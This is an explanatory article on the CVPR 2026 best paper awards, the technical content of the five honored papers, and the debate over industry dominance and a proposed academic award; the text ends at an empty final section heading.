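# The CVPR 2026 paper awards and the call for an academic category

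## How does CVPR choose its best papers?

In June 2026 the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the largest conference in its field, gave its top two paper awards to teams that included researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In a few social media posts afterward, Andrea Tagliasacchi of Simon Fraser University called for a "best academic award", and the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati jokingly proposed an affirmative-action track for academic research.

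Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video. Its researchers publish mostly at conferences, so hiring committees treat a CVPR paper the way those in biology or economics treat a journal article. After the 2026 meeting, which drew 12,200 registrants, CVPR (2026) pointed out that its proceedings ranked second in Google's 2025 Scholar Metrics, which rank publications by how often other papers cite them. That put the proceedings above most famous scientific journals.

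There is some hard evidence that having a paper accepted at a conference like CVPR changes a career. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses data on 150,000 computer scientists to compare authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The study did not estimate the effect of winning a prize, so we can only guess at it. But prizes at CVPR are about eight hundred times rarer than acceptances, so a prize probably affects a career at least as much.

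### Who runs the conference

The non-profit Computer Vision Foundation and the IEEE Computer Society, part of the engineers' professional body IEEE, sponsor CVPR on equal terms. The foundation's *Charter and By-Laws of the CVPR ICCV Steering Committee* (2023) gives a steering committee with 15 voting members general control of CVPR and its sister conference, ICCV. The members of an IEEE technical community, known as PAMI-TC or TCPAMI, also meet at CVPR and vote on motions about how to run it.

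According to TCPAMI's *CVPR and ICCV Steering Committee*, the steering committee chooses a lead general chair for each year's conference, and that person appoints the other organizers, including the program chairs. The program chairs have the most influence on the awards because they run the reviewing and set up the award committee, which picks the winners. In 2026 there were six program chairs, all from universities, and they could not submit papers.

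### From submission to prize

Authors submitted 16,092 valid papers to the 2026 conference, 24% more than the year before. According to CVPR's *Main Conference Program* (2026), the conference had 25,149 reviewers, 909 area chairs who each managed a batch of papers, and 41 senior area chairs who supervised them. Every paper got at least three reviews. Authors could reply in a single page, the reviewers discussed the reply and updated their ratings, and the area chair wrote a recommendation. Area chairs then met in groups of three ("triplets") to settle the borderline cases. Authors could attach the code that trains or runs their model, but CVPR didn't require it and reviewers didn't have to look at it.

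At the end of this, 4,089 papers were in. (The program guide also gives the figure as 4,072, and 4,071 turns up in another official count. Late withdrawals are the likely reason.)

Reviewing is double blind. Authors don't know who is judging their paper, and neither the reviewers nor the area chairs know who wrote it. Only the program chairs see everything. CVPR rejects improperly anonymized papers without review, and its anonymity rules also cover institution names in demo videos. In principle, reviewers can't favor or punish a company's paper, because they don't know that a company is involved.

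Some reviewers do know who wrote a paper. Authors may post a preprint online while the paper is under review, and since a 2023 vote they may also publicize it on social media, as long as they don't name the conference before decisions are out. TCPAMI's *List of Approved TC Motions* contains that change and one from 2014, under which a paper complies with the double-blind rule if its authors can be identified only through outside information, such as a web search. CVPR asks reviewers not to look for authors' identities, but those who already know them may continue if they can be impartial. A big company's project is presumably easier to recognize than a two-author paper from a small department. Hardware can also be a clue, since a model trained on an enormous number of GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models, could have come from only a limited number of places. The rules don't show how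 often reviewers guess right or whether their guesses sway them.

Prizes come in late. Besides accepting and rejecting papers, the triplets nominate some for talks and awards. From 21 to 26 February 2026, just after authors had received their decisions, the program chairs asked area chairs and senior area chairs for their recommendations, and then drew up a list for the award committee. The numbers shrink quickly along the way:

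| Stage | Papers | Share of submissions | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 16,092 | 100% | |
| Accepted | 4,089 | 25.4% | Area chairs in triplets, with program chairs making the final call |
| Highlighted in the program | 578 | 3.6% | Area chairs with senior area chairs |
| Given a talk | 141 | 0.9% | Program chairs, from area chairs' nominations |
| Award candidates | 74 | 0.5% | Program chairs, from area chairs' nominations |
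| Honored | 5 | 0.03% | Award committee |

The five honored papers are the Best Paper, the Best Student Paper and three honorable mentions, CVPR's term for runners-up. There were 74 candidates in 2026, compared with 15 in 2025 according to Paper Copilot's *CVPR statistics*, an independent tally. At eight pages each, not counting references and supplements, the 2026 candidates came to almost 600 pages.

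Under CVPR's written standard for area chairs, an award is for "major advances that will heavily impact the field", meaning work that many people will use or that will create new capabilities. A paper given a talk needs only the potential to be very significant, and a poster can be an incremental step. The standard does not include any criteria about who the authors are or what the research cost.

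Still, award criteria based on wide use and new capabilities probably favor a large, finished system over a theorem or an unusual new sensor. They also differ from the acceptance criteria, under which reviewers are supposed to welcome bold ideas even if the method doesn't beat the best existing score. But the wording is limited evidence of what wins. The 2025 Best Student Paper, listed in TCPAMI's *CVPR Paper Awards*, was about reconstructing scenes from light as it travels through them, which is far from a mass-market use.

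The nominators also had no official figures on how much compute each paper had used. Compute is the processing power that goes into a piece of research, usually counted in GPUs, GPU-hours or arithmetic operations. For the first time, CVPR 2026 required authors to report their hardware and compute use on a Compute Reporting Form, but only a separate committee reads these forms. CVPR does not show them to reviewers, area chairs or senior area chairs, so a judge who wanted to make allowance for a team with few chips would have had to rely on whatever information the paper itself contained.

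### The award committee

A seven-person committee chaired by Derek Hoiem chose the winners. Six members listed a university as their affiliation: Hoiem (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign), Kristen Grauman (University of Texas at Austin), Jun-Yan Zhu (Carnegie Mellon), Angela Yao (National University of Singapore), Tinne Tuytelaars (KU Leuven in Belgium) and Ko Nishino (Kyoto University). The seventh, Deqing Sun, listed Google DeepMind. All seven were also senior area chairs that year, as was Tagliasacchi, the best-known critic of the result.

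Several of the judges have won the community's prizes. Hoiem co-wrote the Best Paper of 2006, and the Computer Vision Foundation lists Sun as the 2020 winner of an award for young researchers. Little information is available about how the judges deliberated. CVPR (2025) described that year's choices as unanimous. In its 2026 announcement, CVPR describes the winning papers and thanks the committee, but doesn't explain how the committee weighed them against the other 69.

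The Best Paper had authors at Google DeepMind, which raises the question of what rule applies when a judge and an author share an employer. Under TCPAMI's (2022) rules for the career awards and ten-year prizes that its awards committee oversees, a member with a conflict stays out of all discussion of that candidate and votes "no opinion". But the awards committee is not responsible for best paper awards at individual conferences, and neither the steering committee's charter nor the list of approved motions contains an equivalent rule for them.

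The closest rule on conflicts of interest applies to ordinary reviewers, who must return a paper if they work at the same institution as one of its authors or have collaborated with one in roughly the past three years. CVPR instructs senior area chairs to take any questions about conflicts to the program chairs.

If the award committee followed the reviewers' rule, Sun would have sat out the discussion of the Best Paper, and Grauman would have sat out the discussion of NitroGen, an honorable mention with some authors from the University of Texas at Austin. Such conflicts are routine in a field where a few dozen big employers, many of them universities, produce so much of the work, and members usually step aside when they arise. There is no sign that anyone failed to do so in 2026, and none of the seven committee members is an author of an honored paper.

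CVPR's double-blind rule covers reviewers and area chairs, but its guidelines don't specify whether the award committee sees authors' names. The names become public before the award ceremony, which was on 5 June in 2026, because the Computer Vision Foundation publishes all accepted papers two weeks before the conference.

### What makes a paper a student paper

According to TCPAMI's *Awards*, the only condition for Best Student Paper is that the first author was a student at the time of submission. This is sensible for a prize meant to recognize a student, because the first author in this field is normally the person who did most of the work.

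The student prize is not an academic prize, because it doesn't limit who else can be on the paper or where the student did the research. A doctoral student on an internship at a company qualifies, and so does one with ten co-authors employed by a company. The 2026 winner has eleven authors, and CVPR (2026) lists their institutions as Tsinghua University, the University of Science and Technology of China, Microsoft Research and Microsoft AI.

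### Industry-supported and academic-only papers

An *industry-supported* paper has at least one author at a company, or its authors made it with a company's computers or data. An *academic-only* paper has only authors who list universities or public research institutes. Some papers are easy to classify. Before the conference, CVPR (2026) highlighted four of the award candidates for the press. One, on how to tell whether particular data was used to train an image generator, is academic-only because both its authors are at the University of Virginia. Another, NitroGen, presents a model that plays video games. It counts as industry-supported because its team comes from NVIDIA as well as four universities.

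Researchers who work for both a university and a company make it hard to classify papers as academic-only or industry-supported. Among the organizers of CVPR 2026, Boqing Gong is listed under both Boston University and Google, and Steve Seitz under both the University of Washington and Google. If someone in that position writes a paper with two doctoral students, the paper is industry-supported if the title page lists both employers, but the same research looks academic-only if it lists just the university.

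The source of a team's computing power is even harder to trace. A team can list only university affiliations but train its model on computers lent by a company, and its paper then fits both definitions. Since 2016, CVPR authors have had to declare financial benefits such as stock, paid consultancy and gifts, unless these are already clear from their affiliations or acknowledged funding. This helps trace money, but the motion that introduced the rule doesn't mention computing time, so an author could reasonably decide either way whether to declare it.

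Authors can also change affiliation before the awards are announced. Nearly seven months passed between the paper deadline and the awards ceremony, long enough for a student to graduate and join a company. Miserocchi and colleagues found that publishing at a leading conference makes such a move more likely. Any count of "industry" and "academic" winners therefore depends on whose affiliation is counted and the date used.

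## What won in 2026, and how much of it was industry work?

Judging by the authors' affiliations, four of the five papers honored in 2026 had industry support, including both top prize winners. The fifth, ChordEdit, came from four Chinese universities and earned the student honorable mention. A newsletter writer who attended the conference, mlhonk (2026), also noticed in *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* that nearly all of the winners came from industry or from collaborations with it.

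Three of the five papers, including both top winners, are about turning images or video into 3D scenes and objects. The other two are about playing video games and editing photos.

### D4RT, the Best Paper

To reconstruct a scene from video, software has to work out how far away everything is, where each object goes and how the camera moves. Researchers call this 4D reconstruction, with time as the fourth dimension. Earlier systems tended to split up the job. MegaSaM, for instance, combines several existing models for depth and motion, then runs a slow optimization on every video to make their outputs consistent. VGGT works in a single pass but has separate output modules for different quantities. Neither system can follow points on a moving object.

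*Efficiently Reconstructing Dynamic Scenes One D4RT at a Time* (Zhang, Le Moing and colleagues, 2025) presents a single model for dynamic 4D reconstruction and tracking, called D4RT. Its encoder processes the whole video once, and a much smaller decoder then computes the position of any point on request.

The encoder is a transformer, a type of neural network that splits its input into pieces and combines information across them. In training, it takes in clips of 48 frames, each 256 by 256 pixels, and cuts each clip into 6,144 blocks that are two frames long and 16 pixels on each side. Some of the encoder's 40 layers combine information within a frame and others across the entire clip, which is how the network matches the same object in different frames. The encoder outputs a large array of numbers, F, that describes the scene. F then stays the same however many points a user looks up.

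To look up a point, the user enters a query of five numbers:

q = (u, v, t_src, t_tgt, t_cam)

The point is at (u, v) in frame t_src, where u and v are fractions of the image's width and height. The user wants its position at time t_tgt, with the camera's viewpoint in frame t_cam as the origin. The decoder D combines the query q with F and outputs three coordinates, P = D(q, F).

Suppose someone walks along a lake while filming a swan, and the swan's beak is at (0.4, 0.3) in frame 10. Given the input (0.4, 0.3, 10, 30, 1), the decoder estimates the beak's 3D position at frame 30, measured from where the camera was at frame 1, even if a reed is hiding the beak by then.

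Most other tasks in this area can be done with batches of such queries. Moving t_tgt and t_cam together through all the frames, with the rest fixed, traces the point's path. Setting all three times to the same frame and keeping only the distance from the camera gives a depth map. Finding the camera's movement between frames i and j requires two sets of queries, (u, v, i, i, i) and (u, v, i, i, j), for a grid of points. Both sets locate the same points at moment i, but the first is relative to the camera at frame i and the second to the camera at frame j. The rotation and shift that align the two sets therefore give the camera's movement between those frames.

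Even the camera's focal length follows, by similar triangles:

f = p_z (u − 0.5) / p_x

Here p_z is the point's distance ahead of the camera and p_x is its distance to the side. If a point 4 meters ahead and 1 meter to the right shows up three quarters of the way across the image, the focal length is 4 × 0.25 / 1, or one image width. D4RT takes the median over many points in case some are inaccurate.

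The decoder handles every query separately, which reduces the compute needed for training. Following every pixel of a 48-frame clip through all the frames would take about 151 million queries (48 × 48 × 256 × 256), but the team trained on 2,048 random ones per clip. When the model is in use, a chip can process many queries at once. When Zhang and colleagues let the queries exchange information in early experiments, accuracy dropped sharply.

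Tracking every pixel still takes a lot of computation, so the team added a shortcut. The algorithm tracks one pixel and marks the pixels that show the same point in other frames. It then starts new tracks only from unmarked pixels. Depending on how much motion there is, this is 5 to 15 times faster than tracking each pixel separately.

Along with each query, the decoder also gets the 9-by-9-pixel patch of the original image around the point. In a test on a smaller version of the model, this cut the error in the camera's position almost in half and made the edges in depth maps sharper.

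D4RT was much faster than the earlier systems that the team tested. On one A100, a common data-center GPU, it could track 1,570 points through a whole video at 24 frames per second, while the best earlier system could track 84. It estimated camera positions about nine times as fast as VGGT and 100 times as fast as MegaSaM. Its gains in accuracy were smaller and less consistent. On scenes from *Sintel*, an animated film that researchers use as a test, D4RT's reconstruction error was about a third lower than that of the best competitor, π³. But π³ was slightly better on one of the four depth tests.

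The team also compared encoders of 90 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and the largest had a 40% lower depth error than the smallest. All these measurements are the team's own. Outsiders would have to rebuild D4RT to check them because the code and weights are not available, which drew complaints after the award.

### O-Voxel, the Best Student Paper

*Native and Compact Structured Latents for 3D Generation* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TRELLIS.2, a model that turns a single picture into a 3D object with materials such as metal or glass. Its central idea is O-Voxel, a way of storing 3D objects.

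Designers usually store a 3D object as a mesh, a surface made of triangles, with images wrapped around it for color. Meshes are awkward for neural networks because they can have any number of triangles, connected in any way. Most recent 3D generators therefore store the distance to the nearest surface at each point on a regular grid. The distance is positive outside the object and negative inside, so the surface is where the sign changes. This works for a teapot but not for a leaf or a curtain, which has no inside. Enclosed structures, such as the cockpit inside an aircraft, are also difficult.

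O-Voxel does away with inside and outside. It also uses a grid, but stores data only for the cells, or voxels, that the surface passes through. Converting a mesh goes like this:

1. Find every grid edge that the mesh crosses, and mark the four voxels around that edge as active. Record where the mesh crosses the edge and which way the surface is facing there.
2. Place one corner point, v, inside each active voxel, as close as possible to the surface.
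3. Store three yes-or-no flags for each active voxel, showing which of its edges the mesh crosses. The other nine edges belong to neighboring voxels' records.
4. Average the material of the triangles that pass through the voxel, and store it as six numbers: three for color and one each for metallicity, roughness and opacity.

The position of the corner point in step 2 is the one that minimizes

e(v) = Σ (distance to each surface plane)² + λ₁ Σ (distance to each open border)² + λ₂ (distance to the average crossing point)²

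The planes come from the crossings in step 1. Minimizing the distance to them pulls the point onto sharp corners, where several planes meet. The middle term keeps the rim of an open surface, such as the edge of a leaf, in the right place. The last term stops the point from drifting when the planes alone don't determine where it should go, as on a flat wall.

To get the mesh back, software takes each crossed edge, joins the corner points of the four voxels around it into a four-sided face, and splits that face into two triangles. The team borrowed much of this method from dual contouring, a 2002 technique designed for grids with plus and minus signs. O-Voxel requires only that the surface cross an edge. Converting a mesh to O-Voxel takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor, and converting it back takes a fraction of a second.

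O-Voxel alone would still be too large for a generator, because a grid with 1,024 cells on each side has more than a billion cells, and even a thin surface passes through many of them. Xiang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress the data. It merges each block of eight voxels into one, four times over, which shrinks the grid 16-fold along each side, from 1,024 cells to 64. At each merger, a shortcut puts the values of all eight voxels in one list and averages them in small groups, which keeps more detail than a single average over the eight would. The network then has to learn only what the shortcut leaves out. When the team used a plain average instead, the error rose by 69% at 16-fold compression and more than fivefold at 32-fold compression.

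After compression, O-Voxel represents a detailed object with about 9,600 tokens, the units that a transformer processes. SparseFlex, an earlier method, needs about 225,000 at the same resolution, or 23 times as many. Each O-Voxel token holds 32 numbers, compared with eight for SparseFlex, so SparseFlex uses only about six times as many numbers in total. But a transformer's workload depends heavily on the number of tokens, and O-Voxel's reconstructed shapes were also far more accurate.

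The model then generates the object in three stages, each with its own network of about 1.3 billion parameters. It starts from random noise and the user's picture, and predicts which parts of the coarse grid the object occupies, then the shape within those parts, and finally the materials. On an H100, a faster GPU than the A100, the whole process takes about 3 seconds at low resolution and a minute at the highest.

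In the team's own study, about 40 people compared 3D objects that different models made from 100 pictures. They chose the new model's objects 66.5% of the time, against 13.3% for the runner-up, Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.1. AI generated all 100 pictures, so none was in the training data, but the study didn't cover ordinary photos.

### ChordEdit, the academic-only paper

In *ChordEdit*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took on a smaller problem and did not train a model. They wanted to use existing image generators to edit a photo from a text prompt almost instantly.

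These generators turn random noise into a picture. At each step, the generator computes v(x, t, c), the change that would make the noisy image x, at noise level t, look more like a picture that fits the prompt c. Older generators need dozens of steps, but newer ones such as SD-Turbo can make a picture in one.

There is a simple recipe for editing with such a generator. Take a photo of a young woman, add noise, and run the generator on it with the prompt "young woman" and again with "old woman". Then subtract one output from the other:

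Δv = v(x, t, "old woman") − v(x, t, "young woman")

What the outputs share, such as the background, should cancel out, so adding the difference to the photo should age the woman and change nothing else. This works well with many small steps. But Lu and colleagues found that in a single big step, the difference is so erratic that it warps faces and breaks up backgrounds.

Their remedy comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least effort. Here the distributions are the images that fit the old prompt and those that fit the new one, and the effort is the squared speed of the movement, added up over the whole journey. Nobody can compute the ideal movement directly. The authors treat Δv as a noisy measurement of it and do what people usually do with noisy measurements, which is to take an average. They look for the direction that is closest,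 in squared distance, to the measurements over a short range of noise levels, from t − δ to t, and to an earlier estimate. After some approximations, the solution is

û = [t × Δv(at t − δ) + δ × Δv(at t)] / (t + δ)

With the default settings, t = 0.90 and δ = 0.15, an edit goes as follows:

1. Make two noisy copies of the photo, at noise levels 0.75 and 0.90.
2. Compute Δv for each copy.
3. Average the results, with a weight of 6/7 for the copy at 0.75 and 1/7 for the one at 0.90.
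4. Add the average to the original photo.
5. If the change is too weak, add a little noise (level 0.30) and run the generator once more, with only the new prompt.

ChordEdit took 0.38 seconds for an edit with all five steps, while FlowEdit, one of the better slow methods, took 7.22 seconds. FlowEdit kept the background about equally well and matched the new prompt somewhat better, so ChordEdit's main advantage is speed. ChordEdit also used less than half the memory of SwiftEdit, an earlier one-step editor that required training an extra network.

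Ten days after the award ceremony, a Harvard team published a replication, *Rethinking One-Step Image Editing through ChordEdit* (Li, Moebel and Wang, 2026). They ran the released ChordEdit code on the same test images and got partly different results. In the table, the background score (PSNR) measures how closely the unedited parts match the original photo, and the prompt score (CLIP) measures how well the edited part fits the new text. Higher is better for both, and all rows include the optional fifth step.

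| Source | Version | Background score | Prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | No averaging, noise level 0.90 | 21.38 | 21.96 |
| Lu and colleagues | ChordEdit | 22.20 | 22.96 |
| Li and colleagues | No averaging, noise level 0.90 | 20.14 | 22.58 |
| Li and colleagues | ChordEdit | 22.64 | 22.16 |
| Li and colleagues | No averaging, noise level 0.75 | 22.36 | 22.23 |

In the original paper, averaging improved both scores. In the replication, it improved the background score but slightly lowered the prompt-match score. The last row fits the theory least well, because using a noise level of 0.75 without any averaging gave almost the same scores as ChordEdit. This makes sense, since 6/7 of the average comes from that noise level. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of noise level accounts for most of ChordEdit's performance.

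The replicators still call the paper "highly insightful", and they warn that random seeds, software versions and hardware may explain some of the discrepancies. One replication doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that the elegant derivation matters less to ChordEdit than the award committee could have known in early June. The practical result holds up better, since the simplified version is at least as easy to run and also needs no training.

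The paper became a feel-good story in China. Its first and corresponding authors were both undergraduates at Guangdong University of Technology who ran their experiments on old Titan graphics cards, according to Leiphone's *CVPR 开幕式* (2026), a Chinese news report on the opening ceremony.

The paper supports the claim about the hardware. Lu and colleagues report that they ran all their experiments on a single NVIDIA Titan GPU with 24 GB of memory. They don't give the exact model, but the only Titan with that much memory is the Titan RTX, which went on sale in 2018. The paper also lists both authors at Guangdong University of Technology, but it doesn't mention that they were undergraduates. The first author, Liangsi Lu, must have been a student, because the prize requires it, but Leiphone is the only source for the claim that both were undergraduates.

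### NitroGen and SAM 3D

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play video games by imitating the players in 40,000 hours of online videos of more than 1,000 games. They chose videos that show the player's controller in a corner of the screen, so that software could detect which buttons the player pressed. After further training on a new game, the model completed up to 52% more tasks than one trained from scratch, but only 5% more of the tasks specific to that game.

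*SAM 3D* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the shape, texture and position of objects in an ordinary photo, even when something partly blocks the view. Few people can build a 3D model by hand, so the team had annotators choose the best of eight computer-made candidates and sent the hardest cases to professional artists. The team then used the results to train a model that made better candidates for the next round. In the team's tests on real-world photos, people preferred SAM 3D's output to that of competing models by at least five to one.

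### Affiliations, hardware and releases

The table lists the affiliations, hardware and release status of all five papers. Most of this information comes from the papers, because CVPR doesn't publish the Compute Reporting Forms of individual papers. The affiliations for D4RT come from CVPR's announcement.

| Paper | Affiliations | First author | Training hardware and time | Code, weights and data |
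|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RT (Best Paper) | Google DeepMind, University College London, Oxford | Chuhan Zhang; status not reported | 64 of Google's TPU chips, just over 2 days | Code and weights: not reported. Data: partly public, partly internal |
| Native and Compact Structured Latents (Best Student Paper) | Tsinghua, University of Science and Technology of China, Microsoft Research, Microsoft AI | Jianfeng Xiang; Tsinghua student and Microsoft intern | 16 H100s for compression, 32 for generation; time not reported | Open, according to the authors |
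| NitroGen (honorable mention) | NVIDIA, Stanford, Caltech, University of Chicago, University of Texas at Austin | Loïc Magne; NVIDIA | Not reported | Weights, data and test environment open, according to the authors. Training code: not reported |
| SAM 3D (honorable mention) | Meta | Xingyu Chen; Meta | Up to 512 A100s; time not reported in hours | Code linked. Weights and test set promised. Training data: not reported |
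| ChordEdit (student honorable mention) | Guangdong University of Technology, Huizhou University, Shenzhen University, Peking University | Liangsi Lu; Guangdong student, undergraduate according to Leiphone | No training; one Titan GPU for all experiments | Code public. No weights or training data of its own |

All of the four industry-supported papers except SAM 3D also had university partners. But the partnerships were closer to the companies than the list of institutions suggests. The Best Student Paper has eleven authors, of whom six were at Microsoft only and four did the work as Microsoft interns. Only Hao Zhao of Tsinghua listed no tie to the company. It's fair to say that students did much of this work, though largely inside Microsoft.

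SAM 3D, by contrast, probably had some university involvement that its title page doesn't show. Five of its authors were interns, and most interns at research labs are doctoral students. Another author, Georgia Gkioxari, listed Meta as her affiliation on SAM 3D and Caltech on NitroGen. If she had listed both on each paper, all four industry-supported papers would have had a university partner.

D4RT is the only one of these four for which an outsider can estimate the cost of the main training run. The run used 64 chips for just over two days, or a little more than 3,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is between $9,000 and $10,000, which plenty of university labs could afford. The whole project surely cost much more, because this estimate leaves out failed attempts, the many smaller models the team trained for comparison, and the work of creating the internal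 data.

SAM 3D must have cost far more. Chen and colleagues used 512 A100s for the first stage of training and between 128 and 320 GPUs for each later stage of training the part of the model that predicts shape. They give the length of each stage in passes through the data, which can't be converted into hours without knowing the training speed. They also had people choose or create about 3 million 3D shapes for objects in almost a million images. Paying for that labor might be as much of an obstacle for a university as the GPUs.

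ChordEdit shows that a team can earn an honor without a company or a cluster, but it still relied on industry. The company Stability AI trained SD-Turbo, the generator used for ChordEdit's main results, and released its weights. The paper still counts as academic-only because the team didn't use a company's computers or data. Companies also rely on each other's releases. Meta's team built SAM 3D on the design of the original TRELLIS, the predecessor of the model that won Best Student Paper.

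## What did researchers ask for, and what has CVPR done since?

A handful of researchers complained about these results on social media in the days after the ceremony. Some wanted more recognition for academic work, and others wanted the winners' code. CVPR doesn't seem to have answered either complaint, although it was already giving small awards for efficient research and for openness about compute.

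CVPR's *Tentative Main Program Schedule* listed the welcome and the awards together in a half-hour slot on the morning of Friday 5 June. The PAMI-TC meeting, where attendees discuss changes to the conference's rules, was due to start at 3:30 the next afternoon, so anyone who disliked the results had about 30 hours to prepare. The conference ended on Sunday 7 June, and CVPR published its press release about the winners on 9 June. In it Alexander Schwing, one of the program chairs, congratulated the authors on "this well-deserved recognition". The release doesn't mention any criticism, but press releases rarely do, and the organizers may have drafted it before they saw the posts.

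### Tagliasacchi's case for an academic award

Andrea Tagliasacchi works on 3D computer vision at Simon Fraser University in Canada and has been a research scientist at Google. As a senior area chair in 2026, Tagliasacchi could influence the list of award candidates but not the final choice.

Tagliasacchi's post, from June 2026, comes down to this argument:

1. Both top awards went to industry-supported papers.
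2. CVPR is an academic conference.
3. Compute shouldn't win prizes there.
4. The student award has lost its meaning.
5. CVPR should therefore have a "best academic award".

Tagliasacchi is right about the top awards. It's harder to say whether CVPR is an academic conference. Neither of the organizations behind it is a company, and its 2026 general and program chairs all came from universities. But CVPR's listed organizing committee also included workshop chairs from Dolby and the self-driving car company Motional, and a technical chair from Yahoo. The conference also has an exhibition and four tiers of sponsorship. CVPR is probably best described as a research conference that academics lead and companies help staff and fund.

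The point about compute is a value judgment, and it counts against the 2026 results only if papers won because of their compute. The Best Paper is a weak example, because its main training run used fairly little compute. SAM 3D fits the complaint better, but it received only an honorable mention. Tagliasacchi also conflates company support with compute, though a company can also help a team with data, engineers or paid annotators.

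The student award still follows its rule, because the 2026 winner's first author was a student. But almost the whole team worked or interned at Microsoft, which gives Tagliasacchi a good example of the award no longer serving its purpose, if that purpose is to show what students can do with a university's resources. There is nothing obviously wrong with the choice if the award is meant to recognize a student for leading an excellent project.

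The post does not define which papers would count as academic. For example, it is unclear whether a paper with nine university authors and one at Google would qualify. The definition would determine how many papers could compete.

### Kambhampati's joke and Niessner's complaint

Subbarao Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Kambhampati replied to Tagliasacchi in June 2026, jokingly proposing a track called "Affirmative Action for Academic AI Research". Affirmative action usually means giving some preference to people from disadvantaged groups. The joke is presumably that professors, who once dominated conferences like CVPR, now need similar help.

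Even as a joke, an academic track is different from what Tagliasacchi proposed. An award goes to a paper the conference has already accepted, while a track is a separate route into the conference, often with its own standards for reviewers, so it can change which papers get in. An academic track would also fit awkwardly with double-blind reviewing, because reviewers would know that every paper in it came from a university.

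Computer vision already has separate tracks for different types of research. Since 2024, program chairs at WACV, a smaller conference that concentrates on applications, have had to let authors designate their work as an applications paper, for instance through a separate track, according to TCPAMI's list of approved motions. Reviewers can't then reject the paper solely because its algorithm isn't new. This rule protects a kind of work that reviewers might undervalue, regardless of who did it, whereas Kambhampati's imaginary track would protect papers based on where their authors work.

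Matthias Niessner, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, made the bluntest complaint, "no best papers for academia". He, too, was a senior area chair in 2026, and he co-founded the AI video company Synthesia. Some people who replied disagreed.

Whether Niessner was right depends on whether "for academia" includes papers written only partly by academics. Both winning teams included people from universities. Andrew Zisserman, who worked on D4RT, is a longtime Oxford professor who also works at Google DeepMind. The only academic-only paper honored was ChordEdit, a runner-up.

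This was a small argument. The posts survive on a site that aggregates social media, and Tagliasacchi's had about 11,000 views when the site captured it. A complaint about missing code by another computer vision researcher, Paul-Edouard Sarlin, had about 92,000. View counts are a crude measure, since they depend on how many followers someone has and don't show whether anyone agreed, but the missing code probably got much more attention than the idea of an academic award. Neither count shows that many of the thousands of people at the conference objected.

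### How attendees propose and vote on changes

Researchers who want to change CVPR would do better to propose a motion at the PAMI-TC meeting than to post on social media. Getting a motion onto the agenda is fairly easy. In 2022, Terry Boult of the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, acting alone, proposed one that would require nearly all authors to be available as reviewers. Twenty-two people signed the 2023 motion that ended CVPR's ban on publicizing submitted papers on social media.

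The process has roughly four steps:

1. The proposers write the motion, usually with a paragraph or two of background. PAMI-TC (2022) posts the text online with their names and employers.
2. Attendees discuss it at the meeting.
3. They vote. Despite the name, voters don't need to hold any position in PAMI-TC. Everyone attending the conference is eligible, as the 2024 general chairs reminded readers of RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily*, a magazine published during the event.
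4. If the motion passes, the result goes to the people who run future conferences.

Voters are usually agreeable. Of the ten motions put to them at the CVPR meetings of 2022, 2023 and 2024, nine passed. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2024 Voting Results* (2024) gives the counts for that year:

| Motion in 2024 | Yes | No | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers must justify some requests for comparisons with closed-source work | 1,149 | 111 | 91% |
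| Authors may reply to reviews in text only | 479 | 768 | 38% |
| Hold the 2029 ICCV, CVPR's sister conference, in Dubai | 751 | 497 | 60% |

Around 1,250 people voted on each motion, perhaps a tenth of those at the conference. Company researchers can vote and propose motions, just as professors can. Employees of Facebook, Apple and Adobe Research all proposed motions in 2022 or 2023. A motion for an academic award would therefore need votes from a mixed group, including some people whose papers it would exclude.

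Tagliasacchi and 14 co-proposers put forward the most popular motion of 2024. Reviewers often tell authors to compare their method with a published one whose code, data and trained model aren't public, so the authors have to rebuild it from its description. Under the motion, a reviewer who bases a decision on such a comparison should justify asking for it, except in easy cases and in fields where rebuilding is normal. So two years before the awards dispute, Tagliasacchi was already trying to reduce the burden of closed research and had won a vote on it.

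Passing a motion doesn't guarantee change, however. The 2024 motions on reviewing were only recommendations to the steering committee. After Tagliasacchi's motion passed, PAMI-TC told members in its *PAMI NewsLetter Jul 2024* (2024) only that future program chairs would be "advised".

Some motions become rules. In its 2027 call for papers, CVPR requires all authors to agree to serve as reviewers or area chairs if invited, and cites PAMI-TC's guidelines as a reason. Boult proposed a similar rule in 2022. Other motions have less effect. In 2018, attendees approved a motion that strongly encouraged program chairs to forbid new experiments in authors' replies to reviewers. In 2024, the backers of text-only replies were still trying to stop reviewers from asking for new experiments.

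In 2018, attendees also voted on the Longuet-Higgins Prize, which honors a CVPR paper from ten years earlier. They let the judges pick one from 11 years earlier in exceptional cases. But TCPAMI's list of approved motions, which goes back to 2013, includes none about who can win Best Paper or Best Student Paper.

### The 6 June meeting and the motion on code

Little is known about the 2026 meeting, where people discussed the conference's rules. It was scheduled to last an hour in the same ballroom as the awards ceremony. According to CVPR, the disputed award-winning papers were also presented there.

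There was a 2026 motion to make the release of code and weights a condition for best paper awards, but it's unclear whether it passed, failed or never reached a vote. It isn't on TCPAMI's list of approved motions, but in late July 2026 the list had nothing from 2025 or 2026, so the motion could be missing even if it passed. There also doesn't seem to be a public vote count like the one for 2024.

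Nobody appears to have turned Tagliasacchi's idea for an academic award into a motion. That would have been difficult in 2026, because PAMI-TC normally publishes motions beforehand and the meeting came so soon after the ceremony. The next CVPR, in Seattle from 19 to 26 June 2027, would be a more realistic opportunity. The social media motion of 2023 and Tagliasacchi's motion of 2024 were both written to take effect at the following year's conference. On that schedule, a motion passed in 2027 would change the awards in 2028.

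### What the organizers have done

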